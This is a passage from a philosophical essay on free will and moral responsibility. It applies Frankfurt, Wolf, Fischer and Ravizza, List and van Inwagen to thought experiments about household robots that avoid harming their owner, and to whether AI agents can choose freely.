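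Black needs some way of predicting Jones's decision, but he could do this without assuming that earlier events determined it. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other, so Black could rely on the twitch.

The blocked robot in the kitchen resembles Jones only in a version of the case where Black has to intervene, because it starts towards the arm and its device has to stop it. But suppose the makers install the same device in the unwilling robot as a precaution. The robot considers the shove, rejects it because it would break the arm, and goes round by the hall, so the device never fires. If the robot would have refrained freely without the device, Frankfurt's argument implies that it also refrains freely with it.

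A blocked robot might also go for years without its device firing, if nobody ever stood in its way. It would choose the short route each day for its own reasons, and by Frankfurt's argument the device would not make those choices any less its own. But it would not be sparing anyone, because the risk to someone's arm would have played no part in its choice. To judge whether a robot's restraint is free, we therefore have to know why its device has never fired.

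The robot's restraint is an omission, and some philosophers who accept Frankfurt's argument for actions reject it for omissions. Peter van Inwagen imagines seeing a mugging from his window and deciding not to call the police because he does not want to get involved. Unknown to him, his telephone is broken. Van Inwagen holds that he is not responsible for failing to call, though he may be responsible for not trying. Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, disagrees, because van Inwagen would have behaved the same way if the telephone had worked. Zimmerman adds that, in Frankfurt's example, Black could just as well be waiting to make sure that Jones refrains from something. *Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* (2021) also rejects the view that responsibility requires alternatives for omissions but not for actions.

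If Zimmerman is right, refraining does not require ability. The man at his desk is not refraining from flying over the moon, but this may be because he never decided against it rather than because he is unable to do it. That would also explain why the unaware robot is not refraining from breaking the arm. The unwilling robot did decide against the shove, so it could be refraining even if it was unable to do anything else.

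Storrs-Fox (2025) notes in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* that philosophers still disagree about whether cases like Black's refute the principle. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) defends a version on which a person is responsible for what she has done only if she has at some time been able to act otherwise than she did. Taken literally, this requirement is modest, since a robot that was never able to harm anyone could meet it if it had once been able to bring coffee instead of tea.

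### Wanting to be moved by what moves one

The unwilling robot without a device is still a problem for this argument. Black played no part in what Jones did, whereas the robot's concern for its owner both rules out the shove and explains why the robot goes round by the hall. A compulsion likewise both rules out resisting and explains why the person gives in. Frankfurt therefore needs a way to distinguish an agent's own firm will from a compulsion.

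Frankfurt first argued in print in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) says that a person acts freely when she does what she wants to do, and that her will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Someone who wants to act out of generosity, and does, has a free will on that occasion, but someone who acts from an envy she disapproves of and has failed to control does not. Small children and nonhuman animals, which Frankfurt calls wantons, act on whatever impulse is strongest without taking any view of it.

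Frankfurt gives an example of a desire that is in a person without being fully his. A father who loves his son suddenly finds in himself an urge to kill him. The urge horrifies him, and he does everything he can to keep it from affecting what he does. Frankfurt holds that a desire gives a person reasons only when the person accepts it. The father rejects this one completely, so it gives him not even a weak reason to kill his son for better reasons to outweigh.

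On this account, a person can be free whether or not determinism is true, because the required harmony among her desires might come from causes outside her control or from chance. Frankfurt thinks that someone who is wholehearted in both what she does and what she wants has as much freedom as anyone can conceive of.

The unwilling robot has a goal that its owner stay unhurt, but its description includes no attitude towards that goal. Frankfurt would probably compare it to an insect dodging a swat, which he considers intelligent but not rational, because it adjusts its movements to the danger but can't deliberate. The robot would then act freely, since it does what it wants, but would not have free will, and the same would be true of the unaware robot. The blocked robot does not even act freely when its device fires, because it wants to push through and can't.

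Engineers might be able to add what is missing by enabling the unwilling robot to represent its own goals and predict what would happen if someone changed them. The robot might work out that deleting its concern for its owner would put him at risk, and therefore prefer to keep that concern. It would then want to go on wanting him to be unhurt. This is close to what Frankfurt means by caring about something. A person who cares about a desire is disposed to renew it if it starts to fade. Frankfurt contrasts this with an idle wish to flick away a crumb, which she wouldn't mind losing.

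Gary Watson, in his introduction to the collection *Free Will* (1982), objects that second-order desires are only more desires. They have no special authority unless the agent also identifies with them, so someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. The same objection applies to a robot with goals about its goals. In his later work Frankfurt puts more weight on acceptance, which can be enthusiastic or a matter of "weary resignation". He thinks people accept their own desires by default. However, only a creature that can step back from its desires can do this, and a second layer of goals may not be enough for that. Watson also asks about desires that come from indoctrination, a concern that applies to any machine whose makers chose its goals.

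Frankfurt has his own explanation of Luther, based on endorsement. He describes Luther as subject to volitional necessity, a constraint that comes from what a person cares about. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* quotes a passage in which he observes that Luther had the capacity to do what he said he could not do, but couldn't muster the will. Lehrer's man, who cannot touch red candy, can't muster the will either, but he need not endorse his aversion and might be glad to lose it, whereas Luther endorsed the convictions that held him back.

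Frankfurt thinks love constrains people in a similar way. Parents cannot stop loving a child by choosing to. Their love makes her good a reason for them to act, and it doesn't usually arise from finding her exceptionally valuable. On this account, a mother who could not bring herself to hurt her child would be no less free for that inability, as long as she was wholehearted about it. The unwilling robot would be free in the same way if it could endorse its concern for its owner.

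### Whether an irresistible concern forces the agent

Zimmerman doubts that endorsing an irresistible impulse is enough to make an agent free. He imagines Connie, who sees a young child screaming for help and bleeding from a gash in his head while other pedestrians walk past. Connie is compassionate and finds it unthinkable to ignore him, so she rushes over. If her compassion makes it impossible for her to ignore the child, it seems to force her to help. An extreme agoraphobe whose fear keeps him indoors is not free to go out. Unlike him, Connie welcomes her impulse, but that doesn't make it any easier to resist.

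Zimmerman considers a reply on Frankfurt's behalf. The agoraphobe stays indoors reluctantly, so only the irresistible strength of his fear can explain why he stays. Connie would have helped even if she had been able to resist her compassion, so her compassion explains what she did, but its irresistibility does not. Zimmerman accepts that in such a case she would be responsible for not ignoring the child. But he is not sure that such a case is possible, because if the strength of a desire helps to explain an action, its irresistibility seems to be part of the explanation.

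The unwilling robot suggests that such a case is possible. It ranks shoving its owner below every other option, but it only has to rank the shove below going round by the hall to take that route this afternoon. If its makers had given it a milder concern for its owner, strong enough to outweigh a minute's delay but not everything, it would have made the same choice. The extra strength of its actual concern makes the shove impossible, but has no more effect on today's choice than Black has on Jones's.

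Zimmerman also objects that nobody can do a thing intentionally while believing that she can't avoid doing it. A prisoner who knows that he has no means of escape cannot decide to stay in his cell. By the same reasoning, a robot that learned from its own specifications that it could never harm its owner could no longer refrain on purpose. But Luther announced that he could do no other, and he still seems to have stood firm on purpose. The prisoner's decision makes no difference, because he will stay in the cell whatever he decides. Luther's and the robot's decisions do make a difference, because Luther would have recanted if he had decided to, and the robot would break the arm if it decided to. The conditional analysis is useful for drawing this distinction, even if it fails as an account of ability.

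### Praise without alternatives

Susan Wolf also thinks that a person may be free without being able to do otherwise, but only if that person does the right thing. According to Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, Wolf holds that agents deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise even if they could not. One of her examples is a swimmer who sees a child drowning and, given her character and the circumstances, cannot stand by. Wolf sees no reason to think that the swimmer would be freer, or more responsible for the rescue, if she could also let the child drown.

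The agent's reasons matter too. In *Freedom and Reason*, Allen describes Wolf's example of a man who earns no credit for his generosity because he is generous only to please his mother. Another man has learned from the generous people he has met that generosity is good in itself, and he is so committed to it that he cannot act otherwise. He earns credit because his inability comes from seeing what is good about generosity.

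Allen asks whether separate standards for praise and blame can belong to one account of freedom. Wolf can answer that both follow from the single condition that a responsible agent must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Anyone who does so has shown that she can, but someone who does wrong meets the condition only if she could have done right. Russell describes two of Wolf's wrongdoers. Rose, a professor, watches television when she ought to be grading papers. She knows what she should do and nothing prevents her, so she deserves blame. JoJo's father, a brutal dictator, raised him to share his values, and JoJo now cannot see that they are wrong. Wolf thinks JoJo does not deserve blame, although he acts on values he accepts and so might count as free on Frankfurt's account.

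On Wolf's view, the unwilling robot could deserve credit for sparing its owner for the right reasons, even if it was never able to hurt him. The unaware robot could not deserve credit, because it doesn't spare the arm for any reason that concerns the owner. The blocked robot starts to do something wrong, and whether it deserves blame depends on whether it could have recognised that a person's arm matters more than a minute's delay. If its only goal is to make tea, it is in this respect more like JoJo than Rose.

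Thomas Reid objected in 1788 to praising people for goodness they cannot help. An ancient author had said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that, taken strictly, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. The objection seems especially strong against praising a robot, because its engineers could take the credit. Zimmerman's compromise is that someone who cannot resist helping others may be admirable without being praiseworthy. Wolf would reply that nobody is the ultimate source of her own character, so nobody would deserve praise if it required that.

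Fischer and Ravizza (1992) object in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* that blame doesn't require alternatives either. In their example, Joe plans to push a child off a pier. Max wants him to succeed but worries that Joe might waver, so Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him go through with it. Joe pushes the child without wavering, so the device only monitors him. Joe could not have done otherwise, yet he is plainly to blame.

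Fischer and Ravizza think Wolf went wrong by looking at too few kinds of case. Her blameless wrongdoers have conditions, such as kleptomania or the effects of a deprived childhood, that help produce their actions as well as leaving them without alternatives. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a weaker asymmetry might hold if it is limited to cases where whatever makes an act inevitable also helps produce it, but they doubt that it would help much with the traditional worries about determinism.

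Storrs-Fox gives another reason to doubt that inability is what excuses people. Someone spikes Krishani's coffee with a drug that slows her reactions, so she cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian who runs in front of her car. She seems blameless, apparently because she could not have done otherwise. In a second version, the drug leaves her able to avoid him but makes that ability slightly less reliable, and this time she fails to do so. Storrs-Fox argues that she is not responsible in this version either. On his account, she is excused in both versions because she is impelled to act as she does, so there is no need to mention inability as well. He offers this only as a reason to think that cases like Krishani's give little support to the principle that Frankfurt attacked, not as a refutation of it.

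A recent objection to the other half of Wolf's view is that praise, like blame, requires the ability to do otherwise, if that ability is defined by a counterfactual test Wolf could accept. She might have to agree, because on her own account people are able to do something if they have the capacities and knowledge it takes and nothing interferes with their using them. The swimmer knows how to stay on the beach and would stay there if she decided to. If Rose is able to grade her papers, then the swimmer seems able to stand by, and the example no longer shows that someone can deserve praise without being able to do otherwise.

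Fischer and Ravizza have a case that would answer this. Martha rescues a drowning child without considering whether to leave him. If she had considered it, irresistible guilt would have made her rescue him anyway. She could not have left him even if she had been inclined to, but she still deserves praise. But Wolf cannot easily use this answer, because Joe's case has the same structure, so if Martha's case shows that praise does not require alternatives, Joe's shows that blame doesn't either.

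Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, has a better answer. He argues that moral norms can forbid people to treat some actions as genuine options. If the swimmer ought not to regard letting the child drown as an option, it would be strange to withhold praise because it was not one for her. Moya (2014), in *Alternatives and responsibility*, adds that when we judge someone, we first ask whether she should have done what she did. Whether she could have done otherwise becomes a pressing question only if the answer is no. These arguments give a good reason to drop the requirement for praise, which is all that the case of the unwilling robot requires. They do not show that Joe is blameless, so Wolf's view of blame remains doubtful.

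The unaware robot resembles Mayr's ideal agent in that harming its owner never appears among its options, but it differs in that no moral norm excludes the harm. The robot leaves out routes through people for the same reason that it leaves out routes through brick. Zimmerman's account of the unthinkable distinguishes the two cases. Connie can conceive of ignoring the child, but she can't regard it as a serious option. Similarly, the unwilling robot represents the shove but never treats it as something to do.

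Even philosophers who think praise and blame require the same control may have to treat them differently in practice. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that we need stronger reasons to believe someone had this control to treat her as blameworthy than to treat her as praiseworthy, because blame can involve serious harm. We could then justifiably credit the robot for its restraint on evidence too weak to justify punishing it for an injury.

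### How the restraint changes when the reasons change

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza developed an account based on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. They apply the test to the process that produces an action, not to the agent as a whole. Jones as a whole was not responsive, because Black would have made him do the same thing whatever his reasons. But Fischer and Ravizza can hold Jones responsible because his own deliberation produced his action, and that deliberation might have led him to act differently if he had had a good reason to.

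Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons from acting on them, and their requirement for recognising reasons is stricter. The process that produces an action must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of them must be moral reasons. But it need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. A weak-willed agent can therefore meet both requirements. Rose, for example, recognises that she should be grading and stays on the sofa, but she would get up if the building were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the agent's own, which raises separate questions about a machine whose makers supplied it.

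To apply the test to the robot, we have to change the reasons for and against injuring its owner and see whether its restraint changes. Suppose an old fracture in the owner's arm healed crooked, and a surgeon needs the robot to break the bone again so it can set straight. A robot whose goal is to prevent any damage to its owner's body will refuse, but one whose goal is his health will do it once he has consented and is under anaesthetic. We could not tell the two apart by watching them do everyday tasks such as making tea. The second robot's restraint responds to at least one good reason for breaking the arm. It can still count as never harming its owner, provided that a necessary operation is not a harm overall.

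Suppose the owner attacks a child, and the robot can stop him in time only by gripping his arm hard enough to break it. This would harm him, however good the reason. The unwilling robot ranks harming him below every other option, so it stands by, even though it may recognise that the child is in danger and that it could save her. If it would break the arm for the surgeon, Fischer and Ravizza's account may imply that it is responsible for standing by, because they hold that a process able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to others. A robot that would not break the arm for any reason fails their test, so on their account it is not responsible for standing by or for sparing the arm at teatime.

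The makers could give the robot a concern for everyone's safety, so that it would injure its owner to save the child. Such a robot might still never harm its owner if no owner ever attacked anyone, but its makers could no longer promise that. A designer therefore cannot both guarantee that a robot will never harm its owner and make its restraint respond to every moral reason.

Neither of the other robots passes the test. The blocked robot's device cuts the power whether the movement would save a minute, straighten a bone or protect a child. The unaware robot leaves the arm alone in every case because it never considers touching the arm. Both robots may respond to reasons in other matters, such as whether to bring tea or coffee, but the process that protects the arm does not.

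Finally, suppose the owner sells the robot and, before the buyer collects it, stands in the same doorway with his arm stretched out. If the robot's goal was to keep its current owner unhurt, it now has no reason to spare him and pushes through, though breaking his arm is no less wrong than before the sale. The unaware robot would still go round him, as it would go round a wall, so it would behave better than this unwilling robot but deserve no more credit. A robot that cared about this particular man would also still spare him, which is closer to what Frankfurt means by love, but it might hurt the buyer.

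Frankfurt's account places no limits on what second-order desires are about, so it could count a robot as free even if the robot wholeheartedly endorsed a concern for owners as such. Wolf's account could not, because such a robot does the right thing for the wrong reason. It refrains from breaking someone's arm because that person owns it, which is like being generous to please one's mother. Even if it served its owner for the rest of his life without hurting him, it would deserve no praise for its restraint.

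## The view that the robot has a real choice and always chooses the same way

Unlike Frankfurt and Wolf, Christian List thinks that a free agent must be able to act in more than one way. He also thinks that a machine running deterministic software can meet this requirement. He defended the account for people in a 2019 book, *Why Free Will Is Real*, and applied it to AI in 2025. If he is right, the unwilling robot may have a real choice in the kitchen even though it always makes the same one.

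### Three conditions

List holds that something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, able to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action it could take. And it must have causal control, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker does not. List doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

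He defines causal control with two counterfactuals. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action only if both are true:

1. Without that mental state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that mental state, the agent would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to do so passes both tests, but the exact state of his brain does not, because he could have had the same intention and raised the same arm with a few neurons firing differently. Likewise, a robot's goal could be the difference-making cause of its movements even though the exact pattern of voltages in its circuits is not.

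If machines can have beliefs and desires at all, as List thinks many AI systems do, then all three household robots are intentional agents, and each controls some of what it does. The blocked robot, for example, starts towards the arm because it intends to take the short route, and it would not start otherwise. But the device protects the arm whatever the robot intends. The unaware robot's intentions make no difference to the arm either, since every route it could intend to take goes round people. Only the unwilling robot controls whether its owner gets hurt. Without its goal that the owner stay unhurt, it would push through to save time, and with that goal, it would still go round if the owner stood a little to the left or held out his other arm.

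List tests whether a machine has alternatives by asking whether we need to treat it as a choosing agent to explain what it does. Dennett, who proposed a similar test for agency, sometimes wrote as if passing it were all there is to being an agent. List treats passing as evidence, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Explaining behaviour as an agent's choice assumes that the agent has several options, evaluates them in light of its goals and picks one on that basis. List concludes that anyone who explains a machine's behaviour this way has already assumed that it has alternatives.

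By this test the blocked robot can choose to try the doorway or go by the hall, but breaking the arm is not an option, because the device rules it out. The unaware robot is less straightforward. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List points out that decision theorists distinguish the options an agent has from the smaller set it considers. Someone who overlooks a dish on a menu could still have ordered it, so something can still be an option when nobody thinks of it. But a diner can look at the menu again, whereas the unaware robot's software cannot represent a route through a person. We can explain what this robot does without mentioning the shove, but we have to mention it to explain why the unwilling robot is in the hall, because that robot compared the shove with the hall route.

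### How a deterministic machine can have options

List argues that a system can be deterministic when we describe it in fine detail and indeterministic when we describe it more coarsely. So even if each state of the robot's circuits leads to exactly one next state, the robot may still be able to do more than one thing. List's toy model follows a system through six moments in time, but four machine states are enough to show this.

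Suppose the doorway and the hall are equally quick routes, and the unwilling robot's circuits can be in any of four states when it picks one. In all four states, it wants to bring the tea and wants its owner to be unhurt.

| Machine state | What the robot believes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both routes are clear | Takes the doorway |
| 2 | Both routes are clear | Takes the hall |
| 3 | An arm is across the doorway | Takes the hall |
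| 4 | An arm is across the doorway | Takes the hall |

States 1 and 2 might differ only in the last digit of an internal clock, which is not part of any goal or belief. At the level of goals and beliefs they are therefore the same state, and so are states 3 and 4. An engineer who knows the machine is in state 1 can say that it will take the doorway and nothing else is possible. But given only that the robot wants tea for its owner, wants him unhurt and believes both routes are clear, it could take either route, because one machine state that fits this description leads to the doorway and another leads to the hall. List calls this agential possibility, and he thinks it is the kind that free will requires.

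One objection is that both routes seem open only because we have left out the clock. List replies that this just repeats that the machine is deterministic, which he has already granted. His claim is that the robot's goals and beliefs leave both routes open. He also denies that only the most detailed description tells us what is real. Unemployment is not a concept in quantum mechanics, but economists need it, and people really are unemployed. Similarly, he argues, we should accept that people have options because the best explanations of human behaviour require them.

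States 3 and 4 are less helpful to List. With the arm across the doorway, both lead to the hall, so the robot's goals and beliefs allow only one action. List accepts that free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agents, and says that if the best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic, they would refute the kind of free will he defends. According to the table, the unwilling robot has a choice of routes when nobody is in the way, but has none when its owner is in the way and its restraint matters.

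List also defends the robot's alternatives by saying that agent-level indeterminism means having more than one option, not chance. He distinguishes the options an agent could choose from the one it will choose for intelligible reasons. A decision theorist would draw the robot's situation as a tree with a branch for the shove, even if it was certain that the robot would not take that branch. On this understanding, the unwilling robot does have an alternative in the doorway. But the table does not support this understanding, because it shows that deterministic circuits can leave two routes open when the robot's goals and beliefs do not settle which one it takes, and in the doorway they do settle it.

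### Predictable choices and simple mechanisms

List doesn't think being predictable counts against an agent. He prefers non-alcoholic drinks and orders one every time he goes to a restaurant. Friends who know this can predict his order because they understand his reasons for choosing it, but he still has a choice. Similarly, an owner who knows that his robot cares about his safety can predict that it will go round him, but this alone does not show that the robot had no choice.

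Unlike the robot, List might one day accept a glass of champagne to please a host, which would surprise his friends but still make sense to them. Nothing could lead the unwilling robot to shove its owner while its goals stay the same and it understands what a shove would do. The robot's predictability doesn't rule out a choice, but the fact that nothing could lead it to act differently under those conditions might.

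List does not think that ranking options and taking the best one is enough for free will. He would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. A chess program considers every legal move and makes the one that scores highest on some measure, but we can also describe it, without mentioning choice, as a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board. Similarly, we can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and chooses to turn on the heating, but a mechanical description does just as well. List notes that the chess case is open to argument, since a rule that we can state only by using the program's scoring measure may still involve choice.

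The unwilling robot, as described so far, is much like the chess program. It lists the routes, ranks them and takes the top one, and "it steers round people" would explain its trip to the kettle well enough. A robot that also moved a knife away from its owner's elbow, let his tea cool before serving it and woke him when it smelled smoke would be harder to explain without referring to its goal. Concern for his safety would account for all of this, but without it, each new behaviour would need its own rule. List, who allows that free will comes in degrees, would therefore have more reason to attribute it to the second robot, although the two might act identically in the doorway.

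Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some AI agents already meet List's three conditions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two cases. One was Voyager, an agent that uses a large language model to play the video game Minecraft. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes Voyager as continually improving its own library of skills by experimenting. The other was Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's uncrewed aircraft. Martela concluded that we must assume both have free will to understand and predict what they do. The drone case shows only what would follow if such a machine existed, so only Voyager is evidence about an actual one.

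List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own. But unlike Martela, he aims to say what free will in a machine would take, not to show that any existing machine has it. He also rejects Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will, because it may suggest that the functional kind is a lesser version of the physical kind. In List's view there is no physical kind, because free will belongs only to agents and not to the brains or computers they run on.

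### Possible actions and endorsed actions

If the robot's history up to the moment of choice left both routes open, nothing in that history seems to explain why it took one and not the other. A light particle in an experiment may pass through either the left slit or the right one, and nobody credits it with a choice. In *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, List and Rabinowicz (2014) try to solve this problem by distinguishing the actions possible for an agent from those it endorses. They add to their model an endorsement function, which takes an agent's history up to some moment and picks out the possible futures that the agent endorses.

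They leave open what endorsement is, but illustrate it with decision theory, where a rational agent endorses the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values the agent gives its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely the agent thinks that outcome is. Suppose that prompt tea is worth 10 to the unwilling robot, tea a minute late is worth 9, and a broken arm is worth −1,000. If the robot thinks a shove has a 90% chance of breaking the arm, the expected utility of shoving is 10 − 0.9 × 1,000, or −890. Going by the hall has an expected utility of 9. Both actions are feasible, but the robot endorses only going by the hall.

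On this account, as in Luther's case, free will requires that an agent could act otherwise and that it endorses what it does, but not that it could also endorse acting otherwise. To be able to endorse the shove, the robot would need very different goals, and List and Rabinowicz think it would be a mistake to require this. The unwilling robot could therefore spare its owner freely without any wish to hurt him. Their notion of endorsement is much less demanding than Frankfurt's. In the decision-theoretic version, a robot endorses an action by ranking it first, and needs no attitude towards the goals behind the ranking.

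In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother has to choose which of her children will live, and List and Rabinowicz think that she cannot endorse either option. A robot would face a similar choice if it could save only one of two owners from a falling shelf. If endorsing an action just means ranking it first, the robot would still endorse the less bad option, or both if they tied. This is a reason to doubt that endorsement is only ranking for people.

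Rabinowicz (2024), in *Two intuitions about free will*, still thinks the proposal was on the right track but finds two faults in it. The model was too extensional, because it had agents endorse whole future histories, whereas people endorse actions under some description, such as "keeping him safe". The more serious fault is that an undetermined action can still look like a fluke. He and List had required an agent's endorsement to cause the action, partly to rule this out, but he now thinks the requirement is not enough. If an agent endorses the hall and its endorsement causes it to go that way, but its history also allowed it to take the doorway, it may still have been lucky to do what it endorsed.

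This worry applies to machine states 1 and 2, where a digit on the clock decides the route, but not when the arm is across the doorway, because the robot's goals then lead to the hall from every machine state. The robot's restraint is then not a matter of chance, but that is only because its goals and beliefs rule out every other action.

### Whether the old worry about determinism remains

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, grants that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, but denies that this removes the worry about determinism. He imagines someone in London on a Friday night wondering whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day. She has the money, she is well enough to travel and her friend would welcome her. By List's standard she could go. But if determinism is true and the atoms in her body were always going to be in London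 all Saturday, it seems she could not have gone, because she cannot go to Manchester without them.

List would say that this argument mixes two levels of description, atoms and agents. Wright responds by describing a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light if it hits the surface around the slit. The machine is deterministic, but firings that look the same to observers sometimes end in red and sometimes in green, so by List's standard either light could come on. Now suppose that a detector measures one atom after its release and shows that it will pass through. It would be odd to still say that the green light could come on this time. Wright concludes that facts about atoms limit what is possible at higher levels.

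Nobody has this sort of information about a person, as Wright acknowledges, but a robot's engineers might. They could save its memory just before it picked a route, find that it was in state 2, and run a copy from that state a hundred times. If every copy took the hall, the engineers would find it hard to believe that this robot could have taken the doorway on this occasion. List could still correctly say that its goals and beliefs left the doorway open. But the case makes it harder to assume that this is all we mean by saying that someone could have done otherwise.

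Wright's other objection concerns responsibility. List infers that options are real from theories that explain behaviour, but a theory can explain a practice without justifying it. An anthropologist might explain an ancient ritual by describing what its participants believed, without showing that they were right to perform it. Similarly, economists can explain what people choose without asking whether anyone deserves blame. List replied in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the same level as agency, so we should settle what it requires at that level. Wright agrees about the level, but thinks responsibility might also require something that theories of choice can leave out. That seems right, although he does not show that there is such a requirement.

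Knowles (2025), a compatibilist, thinks in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that List and his critics both hold too many facts fixed. Incompatibilists ask what an agent could do given all the facts about the past and the laws of nature. List leaves out the microscopic facts but keeps all the others, including what the agent wants. Knowles argues that people do not work out their options this way. If Freddy is buying an ice cream, the flavours in the van determine his options, and his tastes determine which one he picks. To predict his choice, we find out what the van sells, then narrow it down using what we know about him.

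Knowles therefore proposes that we hold fixed everything except the agent's will, by which he means its character, values, desires and intentions. On this test, the unwilling robot could have pushed through, because nothing outside its will prevented it. The blocked robot could not have broken the arm, because the device that stops it is not part of its will, even if the device is inside its chassis. Knowles also counts as external any features of the mind that have nothing to do with the will, such as speed at arithmetic. The unaware robot's inability to represent routes through people seems to be such a feature, so it could not have broken the arm on purpose either.

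His proposal also explains why a lack of options can be an excuse. Someone who says that anybody would have done the same in her circumstances is asking us not to judge her by what she did. But if her circumstances include her own desires, she is saying only that anyone exactly like her would have done the same, which is no excuse. The same reasoning applies to credit, since any robot with the blocked robot's device would have left the arm unbroken, whatever it valued. A robot with different goals might have broken the arm in the unwilling robot's place, so the unwilling robot's restraint is evidence of what it values.

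Knowles distinguishes this view from the conditional analysis, on which the robot can do harm because it would if it wanted to. If someone uses hypnosis or a brain implant to stop a man from wanting to go for a walk, the conditional analysis implies that he can still go, just as it implies that Lehrer's man can take the candy. Knowles says that he is not free to go, because something outside his will keeps him from wanting to. The unwilling robot's makers also made sure it would never want to do harm. Whether it has an alternative on Knowles's account therefore depends on whether its goal is part of its will or something more like an implant.

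### A ruling goal that the robot cannot revise

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List for treating functional autonomy and strong free will as the same capacity. A system with functional autonomy pursues fixed ends flexibly, without a human guiding it at every step. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values. Moral responsibility requires still more, including sensitivity to norms. The paper places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy and argues that List's three conditions describe only that level.

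Part of the argument comes from Robert Kane, an incompatibilist who holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. By this standard, a goal that a developer wrote is not the machine's own, however cleverly the machine pursues it. List thinks no person could meet this demand either. According to the critique, it still matters where a goal came from. But being able to revise a goal is a weaker requirement than being its ultimate source. For example, a woman may grow up wanting to be rich because her parents did, and later decide that money matters less than friendship. She has revised her first ambition, though she was not its source.

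Other parts of the critique are weaker. List calls free will an emergent phenomenon and argues that mental states cause actions, so the critique is wrong to say that he rejects emergence and treats descriptions of agents as convenient summaries. The critique also claims that revising goals requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because a being that felt nothing could not care about its values. List treats free will and consciousness as separate, and the disagreement is about whether caring requires feeling.

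The critique also warns that developers could escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. This worry is fair to Martela, who suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, but less fair to List, who holds that responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. List could accept that the unwilling robot chose freely without holding it responsible, and nothing in his account excuses its makers.

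The unwilling robot fails the test of revising its ultimate goals. It can change its mind about routes, and a more sophisticated version might decide its owner drinks too much tea and stop making it. But whenever it reconsiders its goals, it has to keep the goal that he stay unhurt. If the more sophisticated robot could also care in the way the critique requires, it might have strong free will about making tea, but not about sparing its owner. To pass the test fully, it would have to be able to reconsider whether to spare him, and its makers could then no longer guarantee that he would be spared.

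But the test may be too strict. People usually revise one goal because of another that they keep, as the woman did when friendship led her to care less about money. Frankfurt's loving parents cannot choose to give up their concern for their child, yet few people would say that they look after her unfreely. So the robot's inability to revise its concern for its owner can't be enough to make that concern less free than theirs. If it is less free, a more plausible reason is that engineers chose it and could replace it.

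## The view that without a desire to harm there is no ability to harm

Loving parents and the unwilling robot may both be unable to do the harm they have no wish to do. Peter van Inwagen argued for a claim of this kind in a 1989 article, "When Is the Will Free?", addressed to his fellow incompatibilists. He argued that the principle that leads them to think determinism rules out free will should also lead them to think people are hardly ever able to do otherwise, even if determinism is false.

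### The Consequence Argument

That principle comes from the Consequence Argument, which van Inwagen had been developing since the 1960s. In *Thinking about Free Will*, he gives an informal version about Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who is going to stay in her cell. If she is able to escape, she is able to bring about a future in which she escapes. But any such future would have to break abruptly from the actual past, follow from a past that was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws of nature. Alice is not able to bring about any of these futures, so she is not able to escape.

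The formal version uses "Np" to mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. It needs two rules:

- **Alpha:** if p is true in all possible circumstances, then Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(if p then q), infer Nq.

Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, L all the laws of nature, and P any truth at all, such as that the unwilling robot will go round by the hall. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, set out the argument in steps that come to this:

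1. Necessarily, if P₀, then if L then P. (This follows from determinism.)
2. N(if P₀, then if L then P). (From 1, by Alpha.)
3. NP₀. (Nobody has a choice about the remote past.)
4. N(if L then P). (From 2 and 3, by Beta.)
5. NL. (Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.)
6. NP. (From 4 and 5, by Beta.)

Since P could be any truth, nobody has a choice about anything if determinism is true. Compatibilists have looked for faults in Beta and in the premises about the past and the laws. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya 2024) lists several objections to particular versions of the argument and the improved versions that incompatibilists wrote in response. According to *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025), van Inwagen's newer version is logically valid, although the original was not.

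### The same rule applied to desires

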